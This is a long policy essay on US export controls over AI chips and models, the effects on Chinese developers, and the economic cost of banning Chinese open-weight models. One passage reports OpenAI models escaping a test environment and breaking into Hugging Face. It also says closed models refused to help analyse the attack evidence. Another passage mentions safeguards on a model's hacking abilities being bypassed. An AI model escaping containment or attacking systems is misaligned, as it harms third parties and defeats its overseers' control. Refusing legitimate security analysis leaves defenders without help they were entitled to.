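Encryption source code is the closest precedent for published model weights, since a government cannot recall either once a copy is abroad. The National Research Council noted that the hostile states America most wanted to spy on were also the least likely to respect its licences. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, exported its source code legally by printing it in books and scanning the pages abroad.

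The important difference between encryption and leading AI models is how much they cost to make. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics on an ordinary computer, so withholding American code did little to stop a determined foreign government. Training a leading AI model is so expensive that few countries could make their own if its weights were withheld. They can still use another country's open-weight models, but only a few developers make good ones, and most of the best are in China. If China also restricted publication, the supply of new open-weight models could shrink, which could not have happened with encryption.

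Model weights also lose value faster than encryption software. A well-designed encryption program from the 1990s can still protect a message today, so delaying its spread by a year only postponed its use by others by a year. A leading model usually falls behind newer ones within months, so a government that delays publication by a year can keep others from having the model while it is still among the best. However, its own developers also miss the period when foreigners would most want to build on their work.

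AI companies can also sell foreigners access to a model without publishing its weights, whereas Netscape couldn't let foreigners use strong encryption without sending them the software. A limit on publishing weights therefore need not give customers at home or abroad a weaker product, though they would have less control over it.

Finally, a state can still limit how widely people use a large model by controlling the chips it runs on, but in the 1990s any office computer could encrypt email.

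## What have the chip controls cost each side?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, and of the machines that make them, since 7 October 2022. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the aim was now to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. By that standard, the controls work if they slow China more than they slow the United States.

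Under the chip controls, Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, has lost its Chinese customers, and Chinese AI developers have lost access to their best chips. Toolmakers have lost their Chinese customers because of the controls on chipmaking machines, which also hold back Chinese chipmakers. The chip controls lead Chinese developers to want more chips from Huawei, but the machine controls make it hard for Huawei's manufacturer to produce them.

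### How the rules changed

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its V3 and R1 models. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to cover the H800 and extended the machine controls to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed the even weaker H20. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December approved the much stronger H200.

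The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips in other countries applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units on BIS's performance scale (Morrison Foerster). That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule covers any serious training run. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

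### What American suppliers lost

The best study of the cost to American firms is a New York Federal Reserve paper, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), which looks mostly at an older control, the Entity List. It identifies 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS put on that list or two similar ones between 2010 and 2022. It compares these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers.

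In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total. Judging by comparable firms, their revenue over the next three years was 8.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, and they employed 6.6% fewer people. Suppliers also became wary of Chinese customers who were not on any list, and ended 50–75% more of those relationships than comparable firms did. They did not replace the lost customers at home or in allied countries.

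The suppliers did not significantly cut their capital spending, so the damage looks more like a one-time loss than a lasting cut in growth. But capital spending leaves out most research, and a chip designer that loses revenue might cut research first.

The revenue and employment estimates may be somewhat too high because Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 suppliers whose share prices were hurt more by a later listing than by the first. Including these suppliers gave similar but noisier results.

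The $130 billion is a loss of market value, which reflects the profits investors expect in all future years, so it is not an annual cost. It built up over more than a decade and equals only about 0.5% of one year's American output. Most of the listings came before October 2022, although CEPA attributes the loss to "the new controls".

Nvidia's accounts are more direct evidence about AI chips. When the US government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge on its stock and orders. It also reported $2.5 billion of lost sales in that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. Together, the lost sales equal about 0.03% of a year's American output. Nvidia's revenue still rose from $130 billion in the year to January 2025 to $216 billion in the following year, because customers elsewhere were buying almost everything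 it could make.

Because of this boom, Nvidia has lost less than its lost Chinese sales suggest. When chips are scarce, it can sell to a data centre in Texas what it would have sold to one in Shanghai. The licensing rules reflect the same scarcity. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters who want to sell H200-class chips to China must certify that there is enough supply in the United States. Nvidia would lose more if demand elsewhere fell, or if its Chinese customers got used to Huawei and never came back.

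### The growth of Chinese substitutes

Those customers have started to switch. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a forecast that Huawei's AI chip revenue would rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the chips and data used in AI, Huawei became China's largest source of AI computing power, at least nominally, after the H20 controls interrupted Nvidia's exports.

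Crosignani and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale, as listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number of suppliers overall. The companies also seem to have bought more from other countries. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, sold to Chinese firms for years before its government restricted some of those sales too.

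But finding another supplier is easier than matching Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, and that together they will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The table shows computing power as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million |
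| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100 equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Even this output relies on foreign parts. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, from stocks that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, mainly because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. That forecast depends on China not building such machines itself before then.

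For now, this shortage also protects Nvidia outside China. Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Because of the 1999 satellite controls, foreign buyers turned to a French company that had satellites to sell, but a buyer in Brazil who cannot get Nvidia chips is unlikely to get many from Huawei.

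### How short of computing power are Chinese developers?

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China would have had even less computing power without smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not the computing power that Chinese companies rented in foreign data centres, so Chinese developers had more to work with than the national figures suggest.

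The controls caused only part of the gap. Chan, a China specialist who testified to Congress in April 2026, also blamed weaker domestic chips and a lack of capital. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index (The Next Web, 2026). These figures exclude Chinese state funding, but China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even if BIS had dropped every control in 2023, many Chinese developers could not have afforded to buy as many chips as their American rivals. The causes are hard to separate, though, because investors are less willing to fund a developer that can't get chips.

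Chinese AI developers have emphasized the shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers. DeepSeek grew out of a rich hedge fund, so a lack of money may limit other companies more. The chip shortage also gives developers a convenient excuse for being behind.

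In July 2026, Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, had the problem Lin described. Its open-weight model Kimi K3 drew so many users that the company had to stop accepting new subscribers, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

Developers who turn to Huawei also get less for their money. Epoch AI compares a Huawei chip at an assumed price of $20,000 with an Nvidia chip at about $40,000, and finds that Nvidia's does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. When memory speed limits the work, the two offer about the same value. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably do worse in practice than these figures suggest.

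#### The report on Moonshot

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

This forecast could mean either of two things. If each new model is as good as it would have been on that date anyway, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, and its users would lose only three months of progress. If each model instead brings the same improvement as before but takes twice as long to make, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed and fall another six months behind every year. Only the second case is likely to become decisive, because the gap would keep growing. It is unclear from the report which one Moonshot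 expects. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, but BIS can still grant licences.

Its rival Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already behind schedule on a model with about 3 trillion parameters, which it had planned to release in November 2026. One of the report's sources blamed the delay partly on American companies getting better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and thought the new rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released an improved version of a model a quarter of the planned model's size, and says its new design performs as well as models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, better engineering can make up for some of the missing chips.

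Data centres in other countries also bear some of the cost. Operators in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300, one of its newer chips, fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November. The rule may have caused the fall, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

### Why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had approved for export there. On 15 January 2026 BIS began considering applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

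Beijing discouraged Chinese AI developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chip, to push them toward Chinese suppliers, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The H200 does about twice as much arithmetic as Huawei's best chip of 2026. In 2025, Chinese regulators had already banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and another chip designed for China, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

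The Chinese government made its AI developers use worse chips so that domestic chipmakers would have customers. This follows an old idea in economics, that a country protects a young industry and accepts losses today in the hope of having a competitive one later. Beijing also had a security motive, since Washington had shown that it could cut off supplies at any time. Graylin and Rosenwasser take the episode as the clearest sign that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost.

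Beijing's policy of discouraging purchases of American chips may have hurt Chinese developers less than it appears, because those who could not buy an H200 at home could still rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or buy smuggled ones. The November 2026 rule makes renting much harder. If Beijing keeps the policy in 2027, it will be making a much bigger sacrifice, which would be stronger evidence that it considers the sacrifice bearable. It could still be wrong, since governments have often protected industries that never became competitive.

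### Did the controls keep a gap open?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening controls failed to create a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. They suggest the controls may even have helped close the gap by forcing China to build cheap, open and self-sufficient AI. In May 2023, the best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points on Arena, which ranks models by how people rate their answers (Fortune, 2026). By March 2026, the lead was less than 3%.

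McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Both sides can be right about their facts, since McGuire is describing chips and the other side is describing models. They disagree about what would have happened without the controls.

A policy can keep a gap wider than it would otherwise be, even as the gap narrows. Suppose China's best models trailed by two years in 2023 and by seven months in 2026, and that the 2026 gap would have been only one month without the controls. The gap would have narrowed by 17 months, but the controls would still account for six of the remaining seven.

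To show that the controls held back Chinese developers, their defenders need evidence that these developers would otherwise have bought many more chips, and that the extra chips would have given them better models. The first claim is well supported, because Chinese companies have paid smugglers for chips and rented data centres abroad, which they would not normally do if they had enough. The second is harder to establish, because Chinese developers have done well with few chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, attributes this to China's habit of publishing models, which lets developers build on one another's work.

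Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may also explain the narrowing. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to offset the chip controls (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). If distillation explains much of the narrowing, China was catching up by relying on American AI rather than becoming self-sufficient. The controls could then prove more effective once American companies stop the copying.

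The critics have to show that China would have built up its chip industry more slowly if it could have kept buying from Nvidia. This is plausible, since another study, described by CEPA, found that Chinese technology firms produced more high-quality innovations in response to the American controls of 2007 to 2019. But China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, long before the 2022 controls. The H200 episode also suggests that Beijing would now favour Chinese chips whatever Washington did. The critics can answer that the controls convinced Beijing to do so, and there is no way to check what it would have done without them.

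Even if the controls sped up China's switch to domestic chips, China may have lost more computing power than it gained. China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the US government stopped sales of the H20. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would equal the computing power of about 3 million H100s, more than three times that of all the chips Huawei will make that year. The comparison is rough because revenue is an imperfect guide to computing power and Beijing might have limited purchases anyway. But for the controls to have increased China's supply of computing power by 2026, they would have to be responsible for more chips than Huawei makes.

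The critics' case is stronger over the long term. Customers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which gives it money to invest, and engineers who write software for Huawei's chips make them more useful to the next customer. IFP replies that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so more American sales would hardly slow Huawei down. That holds as long as the controls on chipmaking machines keep Huawei's production low. If China learns to make its own machines in the 2030s, it will have a large chip industry with loyal customers, and the United States will have lost the market and its leverage.

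Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can delay a competitor and raise its costs but cannot determine who leads in AI. This intermediate position fits the evidence up to late 2026 better than either of the stronger claims. Chinese developers stayed within months of American ones despite having far less computing power.

The remote-access rule may provide a better test in 2027. Researchers could compare how much progress slows at Chinese developers that relied heavily on foreign data centres and at those that did not. They would have to allow for the crackdown on distillation, which came at almost the same time and may have affected the same companies.

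## What does an economy lose when it loses an AI model?

The chip controls limit what developers can build. A ban on open-weight models would take away models that companies already use, and the harm would depend on what they could switch to.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version assists in about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has approved 25 Chinese model families for uses that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent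 developer recognized the underlying model.

These details come from the two House committees that reported on Chinese models in November 2026. They chose the three companies as illustrations, so the companies may not be typical. The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But a company may download a model and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of customers with it.

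Airbnb describes its own use as "limited", according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. The company has an obvious reason to play this down while Congress is investigating. But Qwen is only one of 13 models behind Airbnb's AI agent (Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*), so the company probably has others to fall back on.

### Why firms choose open models

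The main attraction is price. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Sinolytics, a consultancy, compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million tokens of output, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at $25. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because Opus is much more capable and few people would use the two for the same jobs.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute made a fairer comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

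Open models are cheap largely because anyone can sell access to them. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 and competing on price. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

A company that runs an open model itself pays no fee to the developer but has to pay for computers, engineers and checking the model's output. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a cheap model can raise the total cost if it makes more mistakes for people to catch. It is therefore more useful to compare what the whole job costs at the same quality.

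Some companies choose open models because they need control over the model or their data. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack code. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so none of its sensitive data had to leave the company. The analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events and took hours instead of the usual days (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

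### How much people use them

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use hundreds of models through one account. According to Nagle and Yue, open models processed about 20% of its tokens in the summer of 2025 and brought in about 4% of the revenue. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories had fallen to 23% of traffic, although their total use was still growing (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026)).

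In the week ending 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens. Of the nine most used models, the six Chinese ones processed 111 trillion tokens and the three American ones processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One of the American models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, is also open-weight, so a ban on Chinese models would not remove every open model.

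Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter made up roughly 1% or less of the market in 2025. Its figures exclude chatbot apps, the developers' own services, cloud platforms and companies' private servers, according to Yicai Global. OpenRouter also attracts price-conscious customers because it makes switching models easy. Chinese models' share of all AI use is therefore probably lower than their share on OpenRouter, but nobody has measured it. Spending is also a poor measure of use, because Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models but have paid the developers nothing.

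A large share of tokens also doesn't mean a large share of the valuable work. OpenRouter users spend more on programming than on any other type of task. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending in November, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10% (Chen, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

*State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that models that were 10% cheaper had only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concluded that price had little effect on demand. But it compared different models, and the expensive ones were often better, which would hide much of the effect of price. The rapid growth of cheap Chinese models since then suggests that many customers do care about price.

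### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI also measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

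AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would match the big jump that closed models had made in April 2026. Open models seem to have caught up by September, when an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview (House Homeland Security Committee).

The lag in other fields looks similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months in late 2025. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to catch up on a test of postgraduate science questions in early 2024, and 13 weeks in early 2025. Open models sometimes match the best closed ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports that they did so on 50 cybersecurity tasks when they had enough steps to finish, and that one open model cost less than a tenth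 as much. But tests may miss differences that matter at work, such as how often a model fails halfway through a long job.

Closed models are ahead of open ones, so a country that bans open models mostly loses savings and control. A country that loses access to closed models but can still get open ones is set back several months.

### What open models save

Nagle and Yue's best-known estimate is that open models could save users $24.8 billion a year. For each closed model that people used on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a standard test. Where one existed, they calculated what the closed model's users would have saved by switching. The savings came to about 70% of all spending. They applied that percentage to the whole market for access to language models, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025.

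The $24.8 billion estimate assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble other AI users and that only price and test scores matter in a model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that users may have good reasons to pay more, such as reliability or a supplier they can sue. Some of the $24.8 billion therefore reflects the value of advantages that customers would lose by switching.

The figure also covers savings that people were not making, so a ban in 2025 could not have taken them away. Nagle and Yue separately calculated the cost of a ban by assuming that every user of an open model would switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This would have cost users between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year worldwide, or at most about 0.001% of world output. The cost was low because few people used open models and some closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, were also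 cheap.

That estimate is out of date because people now use open models far more. It also left out private servers, customized models, and the pressure open models put on closed providers to keep prices down. Özcan and colleagues note that few studies examine the wider economic value. As a rough parallel, they cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national output in the long run.

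### A rough estimate for a ban

Suppose the United States banned all Chinese open-weight models. The yearly cost to users would be

*S × (k − 1) + V*

where *S* is what they now spend on running these models, *k* is how many times as much the replacements cost, and *V* is the value of uses that have no replacement. There would also be a one-time cost of switching.

Nobody has published a figure for *S*, so I'll avoid false precision and take a high round number, $20 billion a year.

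That is about 14 times what users worldwide spent on all open models in 2025, by Nagle and Yue's figures. It is also about seven times what customers spend in total through OpenRouter, which earns $140 million a year by taking roughly 5% of that spending (Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*). The table compares the extra cost of three possible replacements with American output of about $32 trillion a year.

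| Replacement | Extra cost per dollar now spent | Extra cost per year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest closed model that is at least as good (Nagle and Yue) | $0.24–0.84 | $5–17 billion | 0.02–0.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GLM-5.2 (AISI) | $1.48 | $30 billion | 0.09% |
| Closed model at the average 2025 price (Nagle and Yue) | $7.09 | $142 billion | 0.44% |

The figure in the last row is too high for most users because it assumes they would pay eight times as much for the same work. Many would instead choose a cheaper closed model, use an American open one, or drop tasks that were no longer worth the price. The overestimate is worse for the widest price gaps. Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4-Pro, but hardly anyone would pay 45 times their current bill.

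The loss to the country would also be smaller than the loss to users, because much of the extra money users paid would go to American AI companies. Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition, not to differences in running costs. A country without its own AI companies would pay that money to foreigners and bear the whole loss.

Switching would probably cost less than the higher prices. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one it had built into a larger system could take up to six months. Suppose 10,000 companies each had one such model and needed five engineers for six months to replace it, at $300,000 a year per engineer. The one-time cost would be $7.5 billion, or about 0.02% of a year's output. OpenRouter's customers can switch even faster. In early December 2026, use of Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65%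 in a week (OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*).

The value of uses with no replacement is the hardest part to estimate. Hugging Face's investigation looks like such a use, but closed providers could let vetted security teams use their models for this work, and some already give selected firms special access. An American open model might also have done the job, though perhaps less well, since the best one ranked tenth in the list the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models.

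A ban would cost 1% of American output only if these irreplaceable uses were worth roughly $300 billion a year. Even if Chinese open models were worth 2.2% of output, the estimate for all open-source software, and had no substitutes, the loss would be about $700 billion a year. That would be as bad as a serious recession, but the United States would keep its economic rank unless the loss kept growing. The estimate does not cover any lasting effect on growth.

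### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy provides some evidence of what happens when people suddenly lose a model. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

The first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around blocks.

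A 50% fall is hard to believe. ChatGPT was four months old, and even if half of these programmers had relied on it every day, everyone in that half would have had to stop working to produce a drop that large.

The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 users and reached a very different result. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code after the block, with an increase of about 10% over two days. Experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time on bad suggestions from ChatGPT, but two days is too short to show how they would have done without it for a year.

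Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the National University of Singapore compared the share prices of Italian firms across industries and concluded that the ChatGPT block had hurt firms' productivity and changed how investors behaved (WashU, *A cautionary tale*, 2023). But investors may have feared stricter AI regulation in general more than a few weeks without ChatGPT.

The Italian evidence is a weak guide to a ban today because companies in 2023 had built little of their work around AI, and anyone who wanted ChatGPT could reach it through a VPN. The studies suggest that people adapted within days when they had a way around the block.

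### Eighteen days without Fable 5

By 2026 companies relied on AI much more. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Someone had reportedly found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

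On 26 June the department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it ended the order (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had already sued. Its case had some merit. The department had long held that using software over the internet does not count as exporting it, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

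Rival suppliers quickly tried to attract worried customers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could download it and run it anywhere. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model "without the risk of export controls", much as Alcatel had once advertised its "ITAR-free" satellite. The American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

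Graylin and Rosenwasser see these announcements as responses to the order and argue that it did lasting damage to trust in American AI. The advertising may well have been a response, but Z.ai could not have trained a leading model overnight. Chinese models had already led on OpenRouter since early May, so the order did not cause their lead.

Nobody has published a measure of the work that customers lost during the 18 days. The order named only two models, so customers could still use Anthropic's older ones and everything its competitors sold. There is also little sign that they left Anthropic for good, since Claude Opus 5.5 led spending on software tasks in November. But OpenRouter's data can't show whether a foreign bank or government decided in June to build its next system on a model that Washington could not switch off. Such decisions take years to show up in sales, as they did with satellites.

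### When no close substitute remains

The harm from losing a model depends mainly on how good the next best one is. Fable 5's users could switch to slightly worse models, and DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. A company that has customized a model or cannot send its data outside the company has fewer options. For a country, the worst case is losing both the leading closed models and new open ones.

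Even then, companies could keep running the open models they had already downloaded, but those models would not improve. A country that can still get new open models stays roughly four to seven months behind the frontier, if AISI's figures for cybersecurity hold more widely. Without new models, that gap would grow by a month every month. In December 2026, companies in a country cut off three years earlier would be using models from 2023, which could not reliably carry out the day-long software tasks that current models often finish.

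A loss that keeps growing like this could become decisive. The United States and China are unlikely to suffer such a loss from banning each other's models, because each has strong developers of its own. A country without strong developers could, but only if it lost access to nearly every foreign supplier at once.

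## Can a government keep foreign open-weight models out, and at what price?

In December 2026, an American company could still legally download a Chinese open-weight model and build a product on it. The federal government had restricted the use of such models mainly in its own work. The table lists the main measures a government can take, from narrowest to broadest.

| Measure | Position in the United States, December 2026 |
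|---|---|
| Ban on government devices and systems | In force for DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies and some states |
| Ban for contractors and sensitive infrastructure | Direct defence contracts with listed Chinese firms barred; wider ban proposed |
| Official warnings | Federal advisory on distillation |
| Sanctions or Entity List designation | Zhipu listed; officials had threatened Moonshot |
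| Duties on hosting sites and cloud firms | Considered, not adopted |
| Ban on possession or use | Proposed, not adopted |

### Government devices and systems

Governments that act against Chinese AI usually start by restricting it on their own computers. In February 2025 South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred it from government devices at about the same time. One state's order, described in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), also covered contractors using the state's equipment and anyone on its wireless networks.

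These bans mainly covered DeepSeek's app and website, which send whatever a user types to servers in China. An agency can run the same model on its own computers without sending anything to DeepSeek. Banning the app removes an obvious risk and gives up very little, since officials can use other chatbots.

The US Department of Homeland Security went further in an order dated 24 July 2026, which it published only in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The department was worried about the servers in China and also thought the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. Agencies with a compelling reason can request an exception.

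The order covers only one developer, so it would not stop an agency from switching to Alibaba's Qwen. It rests on a 2018 law under which a federal council reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that three departments can then act on the recommendation, each for its own part of the government. Going through this process for every Chinese developer would be slow. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill covered by MeriTalk, would instead bar agencies from using AI made by any company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries, unless they got special approval.

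### Contractors and infrastructure

Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been unable to contract directly with 188 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). But an American defence contractor can still download Alibaba's Qwen without a contract. The House committees' proposal of November 2026 would close this gap by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions.

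How much such a ban burdens companies depends on its wording. A 2020 rule barred agencies from contracting with any company that used Huawei equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract. Under a similar rule for Chinese models, a company that sells software to both the Navy and hotel chains would have to stop using them completely. The committees' proposal, as Smalley describes it, covers only the contract work, so the company could keep using Qwen for the hotels. But it would have to keep the two systems separate and be able to prove it, and some companies would find it easier to drop Chinese models altogether.

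Government contractors would initially pay to replace foreign open-weight models and would pass some of the cost on to taxpayers. Power companies and hospitals would pass their costs on to customers and patients. Most of the economy would be unaffected, including the ordinary business of Airbnb and DoorDash.

### Warnings and the dispute over distillation

An official warning has no legal force, but it can still change what companies do. A bank is unlikely to keep using a model its regulator has called dangerous, while a start-up with ten employees may not hear of the warning. Companies that respond pay more for a replacement, and a warning is harder for them to challenge in court than a ban.

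The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing a warning about Chinese AI developers in 2025, according to Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked the warning and several stronger measures. By July 2026 supporters of restrictions had gained influence, and one of Axios's sources described a slower approach using procurement rules, threats and public pressure on American users of Chinese models.

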